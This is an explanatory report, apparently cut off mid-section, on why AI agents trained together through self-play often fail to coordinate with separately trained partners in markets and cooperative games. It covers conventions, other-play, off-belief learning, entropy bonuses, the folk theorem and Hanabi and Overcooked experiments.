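# AI Agents in Unfamiliar Markets: Why Coordination Learned with One Set of Partners May Fail with Another

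## Training agents together and deploying them among strangers

Firms use software agents to set prices, place bids and negotiate purchases. Many of these agents learn through practice, whereas older software followed rules that programmers wrote. An agent that has practised with one set of partners may do very well with them and badly with others, even when all the agents are competent and a good deal is available.

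In a hypothetical case, a supermarket chain trains a purchasing agent against a simulated seller, and a dairy wholesaler separately trains a sales agent against a simulated buyer. In the chain's simulator, the two sides settle into haggling. The seller opens high, the buyer opens low, and they close near the middle on the third message. In the wholesaler's simulator, the seller opens close to its final price and ends the talks if the counter-offer is very low, because buyers who made such offers there never closed. Each agent closes nearly every deal in its own simulator. When they meet in a live market, the sales agent quotes 82 cents a litre, the purchasing agent answers 60, and the talks end. The milk cost the wholesaler 70 cents a litre and was worth 90 to the chain, so any price in between would have left both firms better off. The deal failed even though both agents did what their training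 had rewarded.

### How an agent learns, and from whom

Most research on this problem uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards the actions that bring more reward over time. Training produces a policy, the rule the agent uses to choose an action based on what it has observed. A pricing policy can be as simple as a table that gives a price to charge today for each pair of prices that two sellers might have charged yesterday.

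Q-learning, one of the standard methods that Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, describe, fills in such a table by trial. For every situation and action the agent keeps an estimate of the total reward to come, and after each step it corrects that estimate:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (reward + γ × best estimate in the next situation)

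Here α is the learning rate and γ discounts later rewards. Suppose α is 0.15, γ is 0.95, the old estimate is 20, the agent earns a profit of 2, and the best estimate in the next situation is also 20. The new estimate is 0.85 × 20 + 0.15 × (2 + 0.95 × 20), or 20.15. The agent mostly picks the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes it explores, trying a random action to find out what it yields. Once engineers switch learning off, the agent has a frozen policy.

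The formula has no term for the other party. A rival's or customer's behaviour affects the estimates only through the reward and the next situation, so the estimates come to reflect the training partner's particular habits.

An agent's training partner is often another learner. In self-play, an agent is trained or tested with copies of itself or with the partners it learned alongside. Cross-play pairs agents from separate training runs, which pricing researchers call re-matching. *Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with two chess players who greet each other before a game. A pair earns 1 if both players offer a handshake or both offer a fist bump, and −1 if they differ. One training run produces a pair that shakes hands, and another produces a pair that bumps fists. Each pair scores 1 in self-play, but if they swap partners, each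 new pair scores −1.

Researchers score cross-play in a two-player game by swapping the second players of two trained pairs and averaging the results of the two new pairs. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) measure the gap between average self-play and average cross-play. A large gap suggests overfitting to a partner, which means learning behaviour that works only with the partner met in training.

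The separate runs in these tests usually share the same code and differ only in their random starting numbers, whereas two firms would write different code. To see whether this matters, Wolski and colleagues built 22 versions of Other-Play, a training method designed for meetings with strangers, and kept the 11 that performed adequately in self-play. In a cooperative game called Yokai, agents from the same version averaged 4.89 in cross-play and agents from different versions averaged 4.85, which is no meaningful difference. This supports the usual test, but the result covers only one game and one method, and all 11 versions followed the same basic recipe, which two firms in a market might not do.

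### Equilibria, shared goals and mixed motives

The handshake problem has a standard form in game theory. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), two people want to meet for dinner and can go to Luigi's or to Fabio's. Each gets 1 if they choose the same restaurant and 0 otherwise. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing alone. Both going to Luigi's is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both going to Fabio's. If someone who learned to go to Luigi's with one partner is then paired with someone who learned to go to Fabio's with another, they will miss each other and both get 0, even though each is following a strategy that worked with their earlier partner.

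The dinner game with equal payoffs is a shared-goal game, because whatever is good for one player is good for the other. In a purely competitive game such as chess, one side's gain is the other's loss. Most trade is a mixed-motive game, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. For example, the chain and the wholesaler both gain from a sale at any price from 70 to 90 cents, but they disagree on the price.

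Suppose the two diners in the dinner example now prefer different restaurants. Meeting at Luigi's is worth 2 to the first diner and 1 to the second, and meeting at Fabio's is worth the reverse. Both would still rather eat together than alone, but they disagree about where. Besides the equilibria in which they meet at Luigi's or at Fabio's, there is a third in which each diner chooses at random, picking their favourite with probability 2/3. This treats them equally, but each can expect only 2/3, which is less than the 1 that even the less favoured diner gets when they meet. Strangers whose interests partly conflict can therefore lose a deal because they misunderstand each other, as in the original dinner game, or because each holds out for the better share.

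### Conventions and norms

In 1969, the philosopher David Lewis based his account of convention on games of the first sort. He called a regularity of behaviour in a recurring situation a convention if everyone follows it, expects the others to follow it, has roughly the same preferences about the possible outcomes, and prefers that all conform once nearly all do. There must also have been a different regularity that people would have followed just as gladly. All of this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Driving on the right is the usual example, and money is an example from markets. Prisoners of war have settled on cigarettes as currency without anyone directing them to, though they could have used something else.

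Among trading agents, a convention might settle whether a quoted price includes delivery. Either reading works if both sides share it.

Lewis's conditions about expectation and knowledge fit people better than a table of numbers. Machine-learning researchers drop these psychological conditions but keep the core of the idea. Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, treat a convention as a set of strategies that earn a high return when paired with one another, much as any two French speakers can work together but a French speaker and an English speaker may not. They also note that isolated populations can converge on different conventions. Here it is enough to define a convention as a shared way of acting that works because the others follow it too, even though a different one would have worked as well.

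A norm is a rule of acceptable behaviour together with a response to those who break it. Suppose a seller agrees a price and an hour later gets a better offer. Traders as a group do better if agreements hold, but this seller would earn more by dropping the first buyer. The seller may keep the agreement because buyers stop dealing with firms that go back on their word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) likewise distinguishes norms from conventions, on the grounds that following a convention serves one's immediate interest once others follow it, while following a norm almost never does. It adds that norms typically belong to mixed-motive games.

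Lewis thought that conventions tend to become norms because people reproach those who depart from them. Margaret Gilbert replied that this tendency doesn't make the link essential. Some norms also seem to survive without any penalty, since people often comply even when nobody could catch them breaking the norm. For software, including the response to violations in the definition of a norm has a practical advantage, because an experimenter can check whether an agent stops trading with a cheat but not whether it feels obliged to.

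Agents that meet as strangers can misunderstand each other's terms or break their agreements. If the buyer's agent reads "82 cents" as the delivered price and the seller's agent does not, both firms want the confusion gone, and a published standard would remove it. Publishing the rule that agreements bind does much less, because an agent can have the rule in its instructions and still earn more by breaking it, unless its new counterparty (the other side in a trade, negotiation or market) responds to the breach.

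### Coordinating at first meeting, or adapting during play

Zero-shot coordination means coordinating with a new partner at first meeting, without joint training or prior agreement on how to act. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) asked which learning rule teams should all use if they build agents separately and cannot compare strategies beforehand, but their agents will have to work together. They give the practical example of self-driving cars from different manufacturers and illustrate the problem with a simple game in which two strangers try to pull the same lever.

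The set-up is easier than it looks, because the teams are allowed to agree on a training method, though not on behaviour. According to *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025), the original version required unseen partners to be trained with the same algorithm, while later work also includes people and partners trained by other methods. A supermarket chain cannot choose how its suppliers train their agents, so the broader version is the one that resembles a market.

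Ad hoc teamwork is an older idea that emphasizes adjusting to teammates. In *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) asked for a single agent that can fit in with teammates it has never met, as a good footballer does in a pick-up game. Such a player goes in goal if nobody else has, or takes a supporting role if the others are better. They proposed testing a candidate agent by choosing a team that is good enough at a task, replacing a random member with the candidate, and repeating this over many teams and tasks. One of their examples is a new e-commerce agent that must work with legacy agents nobody can change any more.

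Hu and colleagues distinguish zero-shot agents, which arrive with a fixed policy and have no time to update it, from ad hoc agents, which work out during play what their teammates do. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because a fixed policy can still adjust to a partner if it has memory. Sriraman and colleagues train agents whose networks carry a record of the interaction so far. These agents probe a new partner early on and then settle on a convention the partner can follow, while their network weights stay fixed. By contrast, an agent that keeps learning after deployment changes the policy itself, and its owner bears the consequences of the mistakes it makes while learning.

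### Why firms train offline

Those mistakes can be expensive, because an agent that explores in a live market charges real customers random prices. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) notes that two Q-learning agents in the best-known pricing simulation needed around 1.5 million rounds to settle. That would take about 171 years at one price change an hour, or nearly three years at one a minute.

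On Tmall, the Chinese online marketplace, Liu and colleagues got round this by pretraining pricing agents on records of prices that human specialists and simple rules had set. Their paper, *Dynamic Pricing on E-commerce Platform with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), warned that an untrained agent would start very badly and might lose capital, and they had no accurate simulator to train it in. The agents then priced thousands of products in field experiments that began in July 2018, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). Before the agents went live, the researchers tested each candidate policy on held-out records, counting a past result only where the past price was close to the one the policy would have chosen. This kind of test is safe and inexpensive, but it cannot show how competitors would respond to a price that nobody had yet charged.

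In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) treat offline training as normal practice and add that firms are uncertain about their competitors and the market when they deploy their algorithms. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), however, raises the possibility that newer algorithms could learn fast enough in the market to make exploration affordable, which would weaken the case for offline training. The cost argument still holds for the methods used in most experiments so far.

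### What can change at deployment

"A new market" can mean several things, and an agent may cope with one and fail at another.

| What changes | Example for the wholesaler's sales agent |
|---|---|
| The counterparty | A buyer's agent from another firm's training run, with the same product, costs and procedure |
| The rules | The marketplace replaces back-and-forth offers with a single sealed bid |
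| The payoffs | Feed prices rise, and the wholesaler's cost goes from 70 to 80 cents |
| The mix of agents | Half the human buyers switch to software, or a third wholesaler joins |

The cleanest experiment changes only the counterparty. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) test agents with the partner they trained with and with one they did not, and call these conditions "partner" and "stranger", terms borrowed from experimental economics. They argue that testing an agent only with its training partner cannot show whether it learned a strategy it would use with others or a convention that exists only within that pair. They turn learning off for the stranger test, reasoning that the policy a firm brings to market is the one it trained offline.

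Other designs change more than the rival. Eschenbaum and colleagues vary the rival in some tests and the demand and cost conditions in others, and Luo and colleagues let costs differ between the two sellers. If an agent does badly after both its rival and its costs have changed, an experimenter cannot tell from the result alone which change caused the problem.

The mix of agents is the hardest change to study in a two-player laboratory game, and it can matter a lot. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites evidence from German petrol stations that, in places with two competing stations, margins rose after both had adopted pricing software but not when only one had. In a live market, all four kinds of change can happen in the same week.

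### The kinds of evidence

Theory can explain why separately trained agents end up with different conventions even when each has learned perfectly well, but its conclusions apply only where its assumptions hold. In experiments with shared-goal games, the agents have no conflicting interests, so when two that score well in self-play score badly together, the cause must be poor coordination.

Bargaining experiments reintroduce conflict between agents. The agents may use different welfare functions, which are formulas for ranking a group's outcomes, such as by the sum of payoffs or by the payoff of the worst-off member. Two agents can both be willing to deal fairly and still fail to agree because one judges outcomes by the sum and the other by the worst-off member's payoff.

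In pricing simulations, the sellers coordinate and customers pay higher prices as a result. Researchers usually measure this coordination with a collusion index, which is 0 at the competitive level and 1 at the level a joint monopoly would choose. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso compute theirs from prices. In their market the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.93, so an average price of 1.70 gives an index of about 0.5. Luo and colleagues and Eschenbaum and colleagues use profits, so their figures are not directly comparable with price-based ones. These simulations allow exact re-matching on a large scale, but their markets are much simpler than real ones.

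A language-model agent uses a large language model to choose its actions based on a text description of the situation. Its habits come from a vast body of human writing as well as from any practice with partners. Tests of such agents can show whether this shared background can substitute for joint training. Simulated and pilot marketplaces allow somewhat less experimental control but have a realistic mix of participants. They come closest to the conditions that matter for economic security, which is the ability of households, firms and countries to maintain income, supplies and payments through shocks.

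## Theory: why separately trained agents settle on conventions that do not match

Two competent agents can fail together for at least three reasons. They may have learned different conventions that work equally well. Their training may not have covered the situation they are now in. Or the market may have changed, so that a convention they both still follow no longer works.

### Many conventions that work equally well

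The standard illustration is Hu and colleagues' lever game. Two players who cannot talk to each other each pull one of ten levers. They receive the lever's reward if they both pull the same one, and otherwise get nothing. Nine levers have a reward of 1, and the tenth has a reward of 0.9.

Self-play looks for the two policies that earn the most together. Let J(π₁, π₂) be the average reward when policy π₁ takes the first player's role and π₂ the second's. The self-play objective is then:

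maximise J(π₁, π₂) over π₁ and π₂

In the lever game, the objective has nine equally good solutions, one for each lever that pays 1. The random numbers that training starts from make one lever slightly more likely to be pulled than the rest. Matches on that lever bring rewards, so both learners pull it more often, until they pull nothing else. A second run with different starting numbers will usually end on a different lever.

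Suppose run A produces the pair (A₁, A₂) and run B produces (B₁, B₂). Their cross-play score is:

XP(A, B) = ½ × [J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂)]

This equals 1 if both runs ended on the same lever and 0 if they did not. With nine equally likely levers, the average is 1/9, or about 0.11. Two strangers who both pulled the tenth lever would earn 0.9, but self-play does not favor that lever because training partners can earn 1 by agreeing on one of the other nine. When Hu and colleagues ran the game with 30 different random seeds, self-play agents earned 1 with their training partners but failed with partners from other runs.

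If all ten levers gave a reward of 1, two strangers could expect only 0.1 on average. Lowering one lever's reward to 0.9 raises what they can expect to 0.9, because both can recognise that lever and choose it.

Separately trained agents are less likely to match when a deal depends on several conventions at once. Suppose two trading agents must agree on whether a price includes delivery, whether silence means refusal, and which side makes the final offer. If each question has two equally good answers and each training run picks one at random, the agents will match on all three only one time in eight.

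### Situations that training rarely visits

Agents can also fail when no conventions clash. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a small guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, which lights a numbered bulb. Whichever button she presses, the number is odd for one animal and even for the other. Bob sees the number and guesses the animal, gaining 10 points if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong. When the researchers trained ten pairs in self-play, the Bobs often failed with other Alices, even though telling odd from even should be enough to do well with any of them. Each Bob had learned about only the bulbs that his own Alice tended to light. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with every partner.

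The same thing can happen to a pricing agent, because Q-learning corrects its estimates for a situation only when the agent visits that situation. Suppose two sellers can each charge ten different prices, so each agent's table covers 100 possible pairs of yesterday's prices. Once each seller settles on one price, the agents see the same pair every day, and their estimates for the other 99 stay as early exploration left them. If a new rival charges a different price, the agent has to rely on those old estimates.

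*Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) sets out a related idea from economics. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player plays the best response to their beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens in the usual course of play. Their beliefs about what would happen outside it can be wrong, and no player ever sees evidence against them.

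The wholesaler's sales agent from the opening example is in much the same position. Because it ends the talks after a very low counter-offer, it cannot discover that some low bidders would eventually have paid 80 cents. Fudenberg and Levine (2008), in *Self-confirming Equilibrium and the Lucas Critique*, add that players may never leave a bad equilibrium of this kind unless they experiment enough with actions they don't usually take. A frozen policy would not change even if the agent experimented by accident.

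Researchers can separate this problem from a clash of conventions. Gessler and colleagues trained agents in self-play in Overcooked, a cooking game, but started their practice episodes from situations that had come up when separately trained agents played together. No agent practised with a stranger, so separately trained agents could not form a common convention. The gap between self-play and cross-play still shrank in all three kitchens where it had been large, and the researchers concluded that poor coverage explained most of the gap.

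### Changed rules and payoffs

Sometimes two agents share a convention that has become a bad one. Suppose the supermarket chain and the wholesaler had trained their agents together, and the agents had settled on 78 cents a litre. At the original cost of 70 cents and value of 90, the wholesaler gains 8 cents a litre and the chain gains 12. Then feed prices rise and the wholesaler's cost goes to 80. If the agents' policies are frozen and ignore the cost, they will still agree on 78. The wholesaler now loses 2 cents on every litre, although any price between 80 and 90 would give both firms a gain.

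A change of rules can do similar damage. A buyer can safely open at 60 cents and work upwards when a negotiation lasts several messages. If the marketplace switches to a single sealed bid, the buyer can't raise that opening bid, and 60 cents is below the seller's cost.

The agent's owner may notice this kind of failure sooner than one caused by poor coverage, because a loss of 2 cents a litre appears in the wholesaler's accounts, while a sale that the agent walked away from does not. Fudenberg and Levine draw a similar contrast in their 2008 paper. A policy maker with mistaken beliefs about how people would respond to an untried policy may adopt a bad reform, but its consequences then reveal the mistake.

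### Other-play: training with relabelled partners

Most of the theory on remedies deals with conventions that work equally well. Hu and colleagues proposed other-play, a method that starts from a game's symmetries. These are ways of relabelling the actions, observations and states that leave the rules and rewards unchanged. In the lever game, any reshuffling of the nine levers with a reward of 1 is a symmetry, but swapping one of them with the tenth is not, because their rewards differ.

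During training, each agent plays with a partner whose labels have gone through a randomly chosen symmetry. If Φ is the set of symmetries and φ is one drawn from it at random, the objective is:

maximise the average over φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

Suppose both policies pull lever 3. The relabelling turns the partner's lever 3 into each of the nine equal levers with equal probability, so the pair earns 1/9 on average. If both policies pull the tenth lever, relabelling changes nothing and they earn 0.9. If each agent pulls the tenth lever with probability q and lever 3 otherwise, they earn 0.9q² + (1 − q)²/9 on average, which is highest when q is 1. Every successful training run therefore ends with both agents pulling the tenth lever.

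It may not be obvious why practice with a relabelled copy should prepare an agent for a real stranger. The argument starts from the fact that relabelling both players in the same way makes no difference to their reward. For any symmetry ψ:

J(π₁, φ(π₂)) = J(ψ(π₁), ψφ(π₂))

Here ψφ means applying φ and then ψ, which gives another symmetry. If φ is equally likely to be any symmetry in the set, so is ψφ, whatever ψ happens to be. Averaging over both therefore amounts to giving each player its own independent relabelling:

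average over φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) = average over ψ and φ of J(ψ(π₁), φ(π₂))

The right-hand side is the expected score of two players who each break ties at random without consulting the other. Two teams that train their agents separately are in that position. Hu and colleagues concluded that if both teams use other-play, neither can gain by switching to another training method, and no other pair of methods with this property gives a higher expected score.

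### Objections to other-play

The designer has to know the symmetries. They are easy to identify with levers. They are also easy to identify in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own, because its five colours are interchangeable. They are harder to identify in a negotiation over supplies, where two delivery slots may be equivalent for the buyer but not for the seller's drivers. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, point out that finding a game's symmetries is, in general, as hard as deciding whether two networks have the same structure. Hu and colleagues acknowledged that they took the symmetries as given and suggested that an algorithm might discover them.

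Some arbitrary conventions also survive relabelling. One of the Hanabi agents that Hu and colleagues trained with other-play used a hint about any colour to tell its partner to play the fifth card. The rule treats all colours alike, so reshuffling them does not change it, but an unfamiliar partner would be unlikely to guess it.

Treutlein and colleagues found that other-play can have several best solutions that do not work together, although the original argument for it assumed there was only one. In their example, two players choose between two levers in each of two rounds. They gain 1 if they match and lose 1 if they don't, and each sees the other's first choice before the second round. Under other-play, both choose at random in the first round. If they match, they can match again by both repeating their choice or both switching. Either rule earns an average total of 0.5 over the two rounds.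 But if one agent repeats and the other switches, every match in the first round leads to a mismatch in the second, and the average total falls to −0.5.

Muglich and colleagues explain that adding a third lever removes this ambiguity. After a match, "switch" could mean either of two levers, so both players repeat. After a mismatch, both move to the one lever neither has pulled. The difficulty therefore depends more on the structure of the game than on the number of options.

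Treutlein and colleagues also proposed a fix, in which each team trains many policies with other-play, scores them with a tie-breaking function that all teams share, and keeps the one with the highest score. They used a fixed, randomly generated neural network as the function. With up to 32 policies to choose from, cross-play scores came close to the theoretical best in two small games. The researchers proved that this approach is optimal for the problem as they had formalised it, but they were not satisfied, because teams that share an arbitrary scoring function have in effect agreed on a convention beforehand, which zero-shot coordination is supposed to rule out. They suggested that teams should share only high-level ideas about how to train, but admitted that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague.

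This last objection matters less in an organised market. Treutlein and colleagues accept that tie-breaking may be practical where a central authority can recommend a rule, and an exchange operator could recommend one to the firms that trade there.

### Methods that need no list of symmetries

In *Off-Belief Learning*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) tried to stop agents from attaching private meanings to each other's moves. An off-belief agent chooses the action that would be best if all earlier moves came from a fixed policy, usually a random one, and all later moves came from the policy it is learning. Suppose a seller's agent sends a laboratory certificate for its milk and then waits ten seconds before replying. In a self-play pair, the wait might have come to mean "this is my last offer". An off-belief agent treats the wait as random and ignores it, but it can still use the certificate,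 which shows the fat content regardless of why the seller sent it.

In principle, every run that starts from the same assumed policy gives the same result. The assumption about the past fixes the agent's beliefs at the last move, so each action there has one value. This determines the last move, which determines the move before it, and so on back to the start. Designers can then repeat the process with the learned policy as the new assumption about the past, so that agents begin to draw inferences from each other's moves in a controlled way.

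The proof requires players to move in turn. If they act simultaneously and only once, there are no earlier moves to reinterpret, and Hu and colleagues note that the method becomes identical to self-play. Putting the moves in an artificial order makes the answer unique again, but it may be a poor one. In the lever game, the second player would assume that the first had pulled one of the ten levers at random. Each of the nine equal levers would then be worth 0.1 and the tenth only 0.09. Both players would therefore choose at random among the nine and earn 0.11 on average.

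Muglich and colleagues instead kept other-play but widened the set of relabellings to expected return symmetries. These must turn the best self-play policies into other policies that score equally well, but they need not preserve the rules of the game. For example, two players might earn 1 immediately by both choosing the first action, or earn 1 a step later by both choosing the second. Swapping the actions changes when the reward arrives, so the swap would not be a symmetry under ordinary other-play. But the total reward is the same, so separate training runs could settle on either action.

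To find these relabellings, the researchers train a pool of self-play policies and search for transformations that preserve their scores. They then run other-play with those relabellings. In Hanabi, this raised the average cross-play score from 8.61 with the known symmetries to 21.64 out of 25. In a kitchen from the revised Overcooked, cross-play also rose, from 6.74 to 15.8, but self-play fell from about 162 to 28. The method fails in the two-round game with two levers, because its relabellings cannot turn the rule "repeat" into the rule "switch".

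Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, found that a common training setting, the entropy bonus, can also help. This is a small reward for choosing more randomly, which designers often add so that agents keep exploring. The researchers proved that in any shared-goal game of the type they study, a large enough bonus leads training to the same pair of policies from any starting point, and these policies treat symmetric options alike. Roughly speaking, the bonus pulls every run towards the same evenly mixed behaviour, until training can settle on only one outcome. After training, the designer removes the randomness by having the agent always take its most probable action.

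In one example, two players earn 2 if both choose the first action or both choose the second, and lose 2 if one chooses each. If either player chooses a third action, they earn 1. Agents trained by self-play learn one of the two ways to earn 2, and a large population of such agents averages 0 in cross-play. With a strong entropy bonus, an agent's partner is equally likely to choose the first action or the second, so gains and losses from those two actions cancel out. The third action always earns 1, so agents from every training run learn to choose it.

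The proof covers policies stored as tables and an idealised, continuous form of training. An earlier version also covered training in ordinary, noisy steps, but the researchers found a mistake in that part and now present it as a conjecture. The method has still worked well with neural networks in Hanabi, where a larger bonus raised the two-player cross-play score from 15.45 to 24.45. In Yokai, the gap between self-play and cross-play closed only when the bonus was too large for the agents to learn effectively.

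Compatible policies can therefore still be bad. Paying for an expensive inspection makes sense only if the other side will act on the result, and an agent that trains with a nearly random partner may never learn that inspecting can be worthwhile. Similarly, in the lever game, each of the nine equal levers looks slightly better than the tenth when the partner is nearly random, so agents trained with a large enough bonus would choose among the nine and earn 0.11.

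*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, by Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026), examines a game with no equivalent of the odd lever, in which two players have to pick the same one of five interchangeable cards. Agents trained with other-play or high-entropy methods did no better than chance in cross-play, succeeding about one time in five. The researchers then let each agent see which parts of the scene its partner was attending to, and trained both to focus on the cards. With these changes, separately trained agents picked the same card 82% of the time. Without relabelled training, the view of the partner's attention or the focus on cards, cross-play fell back to chance. Before they commit, trading agents may likewise need to exchange signals that a stranger can interpret.

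### Focal points

Other-play deliberately ignores the names of things, but people often rely on names to coordinate. The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where they would go to meet someone in New York if they had not agreed on a place. Grand Central Station was a popular answer, although any other place would have worked if both people had chosen it. Schelling called an option that stands out in this way a focal point. Focal points depend on shared background knowledge, which Hu and colleagues exclude by assuming that agents have no common labels.

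Agents in a market often do have common labels, such as currencies, dates and product codes, so the assumption of no labels is too pessimistic for some markets. If the chain and the wholesaler can settle on any whole number of cents from 70 to 90, 80 stands out to a person because it is round. An agent that knows these prices only as actions 1 to 21 has no reason to notice this. Common labels may also cause a mismatch, for example when one agent uses "ton" for the metric ton and another uses it for the American ton, which is about 9% lighter.

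### The folk theorem

Repeated dealings create many more equilibria. The folk theorem, so named because game theorists widely knew it in the 1950s before anyone had published it, covers players who meet repeatedly with no fixed end and care enough about the future. Almost any set of average payoffs the game can produce can then result from an equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than the others could hold them down to.

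Two neighbouring petrol stations show how this works in a market. Suppose they sell the same petrol at the same price and each earns a daily profit of v. If one station cuts its price slightly, it takes nearly all the customers and earns almost 2v that day. The other responds by selling at cost from then on, so neither earns anything afterwards. If a station values tomorrow's profit at γ times today's, keeping to the shared price is worth:

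v + γv + γ²v + … = v/(1 − γ)

This is at least 2v whenever γ is 1/2 or more. This condition does not depend on v, so it supports every shared price from just above cost up to the monopoly price. If that range covers 40 cents, the stations could settle on any of about 40 whole-cent prices. They could also respond to a price cut in many ways, such as with a week of low prices instead of a permanent price war.

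The theorem identifies outcomes that could last, but not which of them a learning algorithm will reach, or whether it will reach any. Pricing agents from different training runs may therefore expect different prices and react differently to the same price cut.

Unlike the lever players, the stations also care which equilibrium they reach. Both prefer high profits to low ones, and if their costs differ, they may disagree about the best price. The guarantees for other-play, off-belief learning and high-entropy training all assume a shared goal, and Hu and colleagues left it to future work to extend off-belief learning to games with conflicting interests. A seller may have little reason to adopt a training method that makes deals easier to reach if it also leads to a worse price.

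### How closely markets resemble these games

The lever game is designed to be difficult, and separately trained agents do not always fail together. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, a 2026 study, compared five training runs of driving agents that had moved between cities, for example from Boston to Singapore. Agents from different runs did about as well together as agents from the same run. By contrast, Treutlein and colleagues describe robots that learn in self-play to avoid a collision by swerving left or right, and that would crash half the time when they met robots from other runs. Lanes and other road features may have helped the driving agents, although the comparison does not show why agents from different runs were compatible.

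Gessler and colleagues also found almost no gap between self-play and cross-play in two of the five original Overcooked kitchens, which they attribute to how few strategies score well there. Markets probably vary in the same way. An exchange with fixed message formats and settlement dates leaves agents few conventions to choose between, while open-ended negotiation leaves them many. Researchers cannot tell from the theory how many equally good conventions a real market has, or how often agents trained by different firms would choose the same ones. To find out, they have to pair such agents and measure the results.

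## Experiments in shared-goal games with new partners and new layouts

Researchers have run most of these pairings in two games, Hanabi and Overcooked, where all players share one score. The early experiments measured how much a pair's score drops when one partner changes. Later ones also moved the agents to new environments, as a firm does when it takes an agent from one market into another.

### The two games and how researchers score them

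Hanabi has cards in five colours, numbered 1 to 5. The players build one stack per colour in ascending order and earn a point for each card they place, up to 25. On each turn a player can play a card, discard one, or give a hint that points out all the partner's cards of one colour or one number. The players lose a life when one of them plays a card out of order, and the game ends when they lose their third.

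Hints are limited, so pairs learn to give them extra meaning. Hu and colleagues found a self-play agent that hinted the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", while a partner from another training run took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

In Overcooked, two cooks share a small grid kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, fetch a plate and deliver the soup, which earns the team 20 points. Most studies use the same five kitchens. In Coordination Ring, the cooks can move clockwise or anticlockwise, and they block each other if they choose different directions. In Forced Coordination, one cook must pass onions to the other across a counter.

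Cross-play scores in these games typically come from about ten training runs per method. A stricter test pairs agents trained by different methods. Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* that the result of this test depends on which methods a researcher includes. Many studies also test agents with people, or with programs that imitate recorded human play.

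### The first demonstrations

In 2020, Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with what was then the best self-play method for Hanabi, using four network designs and three seeds for each. The agents scored an average of 23.97 with the partners they had trained with and 2.52 with partners from other runs. Other-play, which shuffles the colours each partner sees during training, raised the average with partners from other runs to 15.32 and left the score with training partners almost unchanged.

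A simpler addition, having the agents also predict during training whether each card was safe to play or discard, helped slightly more. These agents averaged 17.65 in cross-play without shuffling and 22.07 with it. Hu and colleagues think the prediction task made agents rely more on what they knew about the cards and less on private signals.

Twenty members of a board game club then each played one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. Pairs with the other-play agent averaged 15.75 points and lost all three lives in 45% of games, while pairs with the self-play agent averaged 9.15 points and lost all three lives in 85%. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, so its score with unfamiliar but nearly identical agents was a poor guide to how it would do with people.

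In 2019, Micah Carroll and colleagues introduced Overcooked to this research and showed that self-play agents did much worse with people than with copies of themselves. They got better results by training a program to imitate recorded human players and then training an agent to work with that program. In 2021, DJ Strouse and colleagues introduced fictitious co-play, a method that doesn't need the recordings. They trained several pairs of agents in self-play, saved frozen copies from the beginning, middle and end of training, and then trained a new agent with these copies as partners. The early copies play clumsily, so the new agent also practises with less skilled partners.

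In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) later compared the two kinds of training under similar conditions. In Forced Coordination, ordinary self-play agents averaged 200 points with their own partners and 10 with strangers. Agents trained by fictitious co-play averaged 140 with strangers, but only 128 with copies of themselves. Fictitious co-play made agents much more compatible with strangers but left them well short of the best possible score.

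### Partners from other training methods

Yu and colleagues studied why Hanabi agents work better with some new partners than with others. They trained ten agents with each of three self-play methods and tested all 900 pairings, playing 10,000 games for each. For each pairing, they also measured how often the new partner would choose the same action as the agent's training partner in the same situation. This share correlated closely with the score, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Agents did well with new partners that behaved like their training partners, regardless of which method had trained the new partners.

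The researchers then tried to make agents less dependent on this resemblance by replacing 20% of the partner's actions with random ones during the last fifth of training. For agents trained with the method Hu and colleagues used, the average score with partners trained with the other two methods rose from 11.32 to 13.19. The other two kinds of agent also improved.

Other-play lowered scores in Yu and colleagues' experiment, although it had raised them in Hu and colleagues' experiment with the same underlying method. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, cross-play between agents from the same method fell from 14.12 to 11.35, and cross-play with the other methods fell from 11.32 to 9.25. Hu and colleagues had seen a rise from 2.52 to 15.32. Their agents had four different network designs, while those of Yu and colleagues differed only in their seeds and were far more compatible to begin with.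 Other-play may therefore have had less incompatibility to reduce in Yu and colleagues' agents.

### Varying the kitchen instead of the partner

Fictitious co-play prepares an agent for new partners in a kitchen it knows. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) instead trained agents only through self-play, in a constantly changing environment.

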